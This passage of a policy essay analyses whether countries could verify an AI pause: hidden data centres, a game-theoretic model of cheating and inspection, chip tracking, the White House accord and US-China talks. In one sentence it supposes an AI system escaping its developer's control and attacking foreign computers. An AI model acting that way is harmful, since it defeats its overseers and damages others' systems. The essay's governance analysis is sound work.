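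Electricity use will become a weaker clue as chips improve. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* describes a site in Nebraska with about 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 MW of power for its computers. It projects that by late 2028 the site will have 904,000 H100-equivalents and 395 MW. Computing power would grow to about 4.5 times its current level while electricity use rose by two-thirds, so a site with today's computing power could be much less conspicuous by then.

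Outsiders can locate a data center without knowing who uses it or what for. Epoch AI identifies sites from news reports, permits and satellite images, and estimates their computing power partly from their cooling equipment. Yet it lists Google DeepMind only as a "speculative" user of the Omaha site. In 404 Media's *Researchers are hunting America for hidden datacenters*, Epoch AI says that companies sometimes keep rental arrangements secret and that sites below 100 MW are less likely to be reported.

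Companies' announcements are not always reliable either. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared announcements with images of sites in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis, and found inconsistencies at both. The companies had openly declared these projects and had nothing to gain from complete secrecy, so a state that wanted to hide a site would presumably do more to conceal it.

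### A pause with a clock

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) asks how long two countries could keep an agreement to pause frontier AI when either might secretly resume work. In the scenario, one country is six months ahead of the other, and both stop making their models more capable but continue safety research.

The follower normally advances by doing its own research and by learning from the leader. Suppose the leader has stopped 100 units ahead, and the follower closes 16.7 of them in the first month, 13.3 by learning from the leader and 3.4 through its own research. There is less to learn as the gap closes, so once the gap is down to 50 units, the follower gains only about 10 a month. Catching up therefore takes about 12 months, compared with six at the initial pace. In Gan's full model, the follower's own research can also speed up, and the follower gets 81% of its initial progress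 from the leader.

During the pause, both countries keep installing chips. Computing power doubles every six months, and research speed rises with its square root. After two years, the follower has 16 times as much computing power and can do its own research four times as fast. If it started cheating then, it would catch up in 5.74 months instead of 12, even though the gap had not changed, and the leader would have less than half as much time to respond.

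Gan then asks whether inspectors could deter the follower. Each country's payoff is 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that cheats without being caught in time gets 3.2, and one that stays paused while its rival advances gets 0.6. These payoffs create a prisoner's dilemma, so neither country would pause without monitoring.

1. If inspectors catch the cheat in time, the other country restarts its programme and the cheat gets 1. If they catch it with probability p, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2p on average. This is no better than the 2.5 from compliance once p reaches 32%.
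2. Inspectors who would discover a secret programme at an average rate of m times a month have a 1 − e^(−mw) chance of finding it within a window of w months. To reach 32%, m must be at least 0.383/w.
3. Monitoring costs each country 27m. A mutual pause is worth only 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will accept an m above 1.5/27, or 0.0556.
4. The window must therefore be at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months.

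| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Is the agreement possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 1.80 | No |

The cost of monitoring exceeds 1.5 after 18.9 months. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but the countries would rather race than pay for them. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can hold until at least month 31.8. Gan assumes a planned pause of 36 months, and by month 31.8 a cheating country would no longer have time to catch up before the scheduled restart. The model stops applying at that point, so the 31.8-month limit doesn't mean that monitoring fails then.

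### How much the result depends on its assumptions

Gan describes the numbers as a scenario, not as estimates. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's worked example, and there is no evidence on how much each country values survival and control. Small changes in these numbers can shift the date considerably.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement is possible |
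|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The two countries commit to equal safety research and can verify it | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never possible |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

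The last two rows suggest that an agreement between close rivals is harder to keep. A follower that relies on its own research doesn't slow down as it approaches the leader, so it can catch up in 4.4 months if it has the same computing power. China and the United States released similar numbers of models in 2025, but these counts don't measure computing power, which matters more here.

The model also assumes that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival passes it. In Gan's example, a follower that cheated from the start would overtake the paused leader, but the leader would restart at month 36 and still be the first to develop AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If only that final goal mattered, the follower's cheating wouldn't be decisive. The clock therefore applies to temporary leads that a country could use, for example, to launch a cyberattack.

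Changing the assumed danger has an even larger effect. The payoffs above assume a 40% chance of catastrophe if both countries race, but the scenario used for the catch-up times implies about 80%. At 80%, the leader would rather stay paused than respond to cheating, so its threat to restart isn't credible and no amount of monitoring would deter the follower. Safety research makes a race less dangerous after about six months, and the agreement is then possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the risk is only 28%, the agreement is possible for almost no time, because the countries gain too little from a pause to pay for inspectors.

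In the model, considerable danger also remains even when monitoring deters cheating. A 32% chance of detection is enough to make cheating unprofitable on average, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that success rate to 10% at the start of the pause would require monitoring that cost each country about 5.2, over three times its gain from the agreement. A government worried about an irrational or overconfident rival might reasonably refuse to sign.

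In Gan's model, monitoring costs money but reveals no secrets, so the model leaves out the conflict between inspection and security that Coe and Vaynman consider central. It also assumes that inspectors never raise false alarms. Both simplifications make an agreement look easier. But the model also leaves out repeated renewals, which could give the countries more reason to cooperate.

Gan also assumes that a cheating follower can secretly use its whole research programme, which seems too pessimistic if inspectors are watching its main data centres. The formulas imply that a secret programme begun at month 24 with one-sixteenth of that computing power would need 12 months to catch up, the same time an unrestricted programme would need if it began at the start. Inspectors could therefore gain the leader a lot of time by keeping most chips out of a secret programme, even if they couldn't find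 every hidden site.

### What inspectors might be able to check

Barnett describes an agreement meant to do this. States would prohibit training runs above a certain size, move large clusters into monitored data centres, and track chip production so that only those centres received new chips. They would also restrict research that made the limits less effective. Unlike Gan's pause, this plan would directly limit the computing power available to a hidden programme.

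It would need several kinds of verification, each with its own difficulties.

| What inspectors need to know | Possible methods | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Whether there are undeclared sites | Chip records, satellite images, power use, inspections | Small sites, smuggled chips and military bases |
| What declared sites are doing | Monitoring of chips and of data entering and leaving | Tampering, and work done elsewhere |
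| Whether anybody is doing banned research | Whistleblowers, interviews, reviews of computer code | Some research needs very few chips |
| Whether anyone still has a banned model | Monitoring of the chips that could run it | Copies are small and easy to hide |

Chip production is the most promising place to start, because few factories make advanced chips. Existing chips are harder to account for, since smuggled ones leave few records and governments might stockpile chips before an agreement took effect. Barnett also expects states to resist letting rivals into military data centres.

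*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests borrowing a practice from nuclear inspectors, who check a building's design for hidden rooms. It also suggests using records from suppliers of other specialised equipment, since a data centre needs much more than chips. The paper concedes that underwater or very secure sites would be hard to find with these methods.

For declared sites, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes devices that record a hash of everything passing through the cables into and out of a data centre. A hash is a short code calculated from data that doesn't reveal the contents, but would almost certainly be different if the data were changed. An auditor could later demand the original data, check that it matched the hash, and examine it in a facility designed to protect secrets. This could reduce the conflict between inspection and security, since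 most of the data would never leave the owner's control. The devices would not detect an undeclared site or stop an employee from carrying out a disk.

Research restrictions are probably the weakest part. Scher lists 28 possible measures, including secure channels for whistleblowers, resident auditors and international search warrants, but says some are not ready to use and others may prove undesirable. Five, such as public statements by leaders that secret projects are a serious offence, are not verification in the usual sense. Scher guesses that making the research illegal might reduce it to 1–10% of its previous level, but calls this speculative. The remaining research could still matter if a government funded it.

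Continued research would also make every other check harder. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the low end, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years, which would still require a site that inspectors might find. At the high end, it would need about 28, which would fit in a cupboard.

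Barnett and Scher both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supports an international halt to superintelligence, and both start from the same draft treaty. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that the plan would work. Their accounts of the plan's difficulties are more persuasive, because they would presumably prefer it to have fewer.

### Why governments say they are racing

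According to the secrecy claim, governments will speed up because they fear hidden programmes. American officials, however, have mostly talked in public about competition that everyone can see. The White House titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race* and described the goal as global dominance. Earlier that year, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled leading American ones and that anyone could download, and President Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry.

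Statements from late 2026 also emphasise American leadership, and none relies on a secret Chinese programme. After meeting Xi Jinping in September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve that leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In November he said the United States was proud to lead the world in superintelligence, and opposed any "globalist" regulation that might stifle it. The federal task force he created in October also has the job of keeping the country ahead.

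Officials might keep some fears private, since a public accusation could expose their sources. But they sometimes voice such fears, as they did in the public argument over the missile gap. The recent statements are also mostly American and mostly from one administration, so they are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders believe.

American chip policy is also hard to explain by fear of a hidden programme alone. In November the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Yet VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the United States has allowed some sales under licence, including Nvidia's H200, a more powerful successor to the H100. A government that expected China to use those chips in a decisive secret project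 would probably not allow their sale. The policy looks more like an attempt to balance keeping a technological lead against earning export revenue.

Rival governments are developing AI openly and no agreement forbids it, so each already knows that the other is racing and passes the belief threshold without suspecting a secret programme. Secrecy might still affect how fast they race, because neither knows exactly how advanced the other's unreleased models are. It would matter much more after an agreement to pause, when a hidden programme would be the main way to gain a lead. The secrecy claim therefore explains why a pause might fail better than it explains why the current race began.

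### The White House accord

The American government has so far preferred voluntary promises to binding limits. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a single page with four layers of control.

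1. Each company monitors its models during training and use, including for signs of hacking.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works.
3. An outside auditor checks it independently.
4. A committee of the board reviews the results and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They committed to having minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and said they would aim to have a board committee review compliance by the same date.

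These are more specific than the original promises, and an auditor who examines models during training might learn about dangerous ones before release. But the accord has no formal enforcement, as Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) points out. Trump called it "morally binding". Each company hires its own auditors, and the audit reports go to a committee of its own board. The four layers would not show a rival company, let alone the Chinese government, how capable an unreleased model was or how fast its developer was progressing.

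The accord is weak evidence that more participants make a technology harder to govern. Only six companies had to agree, and they did so quickly, but a government could enforce very little of what they agreed to. The accord also leaves out many developers, including every Chinese one. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated their own safety frameworks in 2025, so similar voluntary promises were common before the accord.

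The administration could have asked Congress for a law that bound all American developers, but it did not want sweeping legislation, so it chose what Trump called "self-policing." The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, may learn more than the auditors do. It is investigating several AI companies, and Baker Botts expects it to compel testimony and documents.

### The talks between the United States and China

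Four days before the accord, the United States announced a dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of superintelligence, and a channel for reporting incidents. China confirmed both the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are almost identical except that the Chinese version uses "AI" where the American one uses "SI". Both countries promised another exchange by the end of November.

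On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue would help to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two countries to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. His remarks come closer than any other official statement to the idea that uncertainty about a rival is itself dangerous. But the two countries could exchange test methods without revealing their test results.

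Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, said Xi had told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, which is broader and less specific than the agreement Bessent described.

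The agreement is hard to assess without a text. The reference to major actions might leave room for autonomy in smaller ones, and Bessent did not say how either country would check what the other was doing. Inspectors would have difficulty verifying compliance even with full access to a weapon, because a software update could change how much the weapon does on its own. Xi had reached a similar but narrower understanding with President Biden in November 2024, which the White House put in writing and which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

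The incident channel has clearer value. It could stop one government from mistaking an accident for a deliberate attack, for example if an AI system escaped its developer's control and attacked foreign computers. But it depends on each government choosing to report, and a country that wanted to hide a programme could say nothing, so the channel does little to help detect deliberate cheating sooner.

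### Whether the two-party forum supports the first claim

The United States and China may have chosen to talk alone because two governments can agree more easily than a hundred. Most frontier developers are in these two countries, so including others would add little capability but many more views to reconcile. The two governments agreed on an incident channel in one summit, while the autonomous weapons talks in Geneva have lasted more than a decade.

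The choice of forum is weak evidence for this explanation, because other motives would have led to the same choice. The two presidents were already meeting about tariffs and farm purchases. Trump rejects international regulation in general, and bilateral talks let him avoid it. Governments that want few constraints may prefer a small forum because they can control its agenda, just as some seem to have preferred the consensus rule in Geneva.

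So far, having only two parties has not produced a deep agreement either. The Geneva conference ended the same month with a weak text, but that text was a written mandate to keep working. The Shenzhen meeting produced an oral understanding that only one side has described in detail. In both cases, the powerful states were reluctant to accept binding limits, and excluding the other 126 governments did not change that. However, the dialogue is only a few months old, and early US-Soviet arms control talks also began with modest steps such as a hotline.

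A better test would be whether the two countries can agree on something that requires sacrifices from both, such as a limit on training that is checked by inspections. If they succeeded and a larger forum failed, the participation claim would look stronger. The test would be fairer if the larger forum included the same two governments and discussed the same limit.

Agreement between two governments may also not be enough for long. Other countries produced 17 frontier models in 2025, a small share of the total, but cheaper training would let more countries and companies build models as capable as today's best. Even at the slowest rate of improvement that Barnett cites, a training run would need about a ninth as many chips after two years. A limit that depended on only two governments in 2026 might then need the consent of several more that had no part in writing it.
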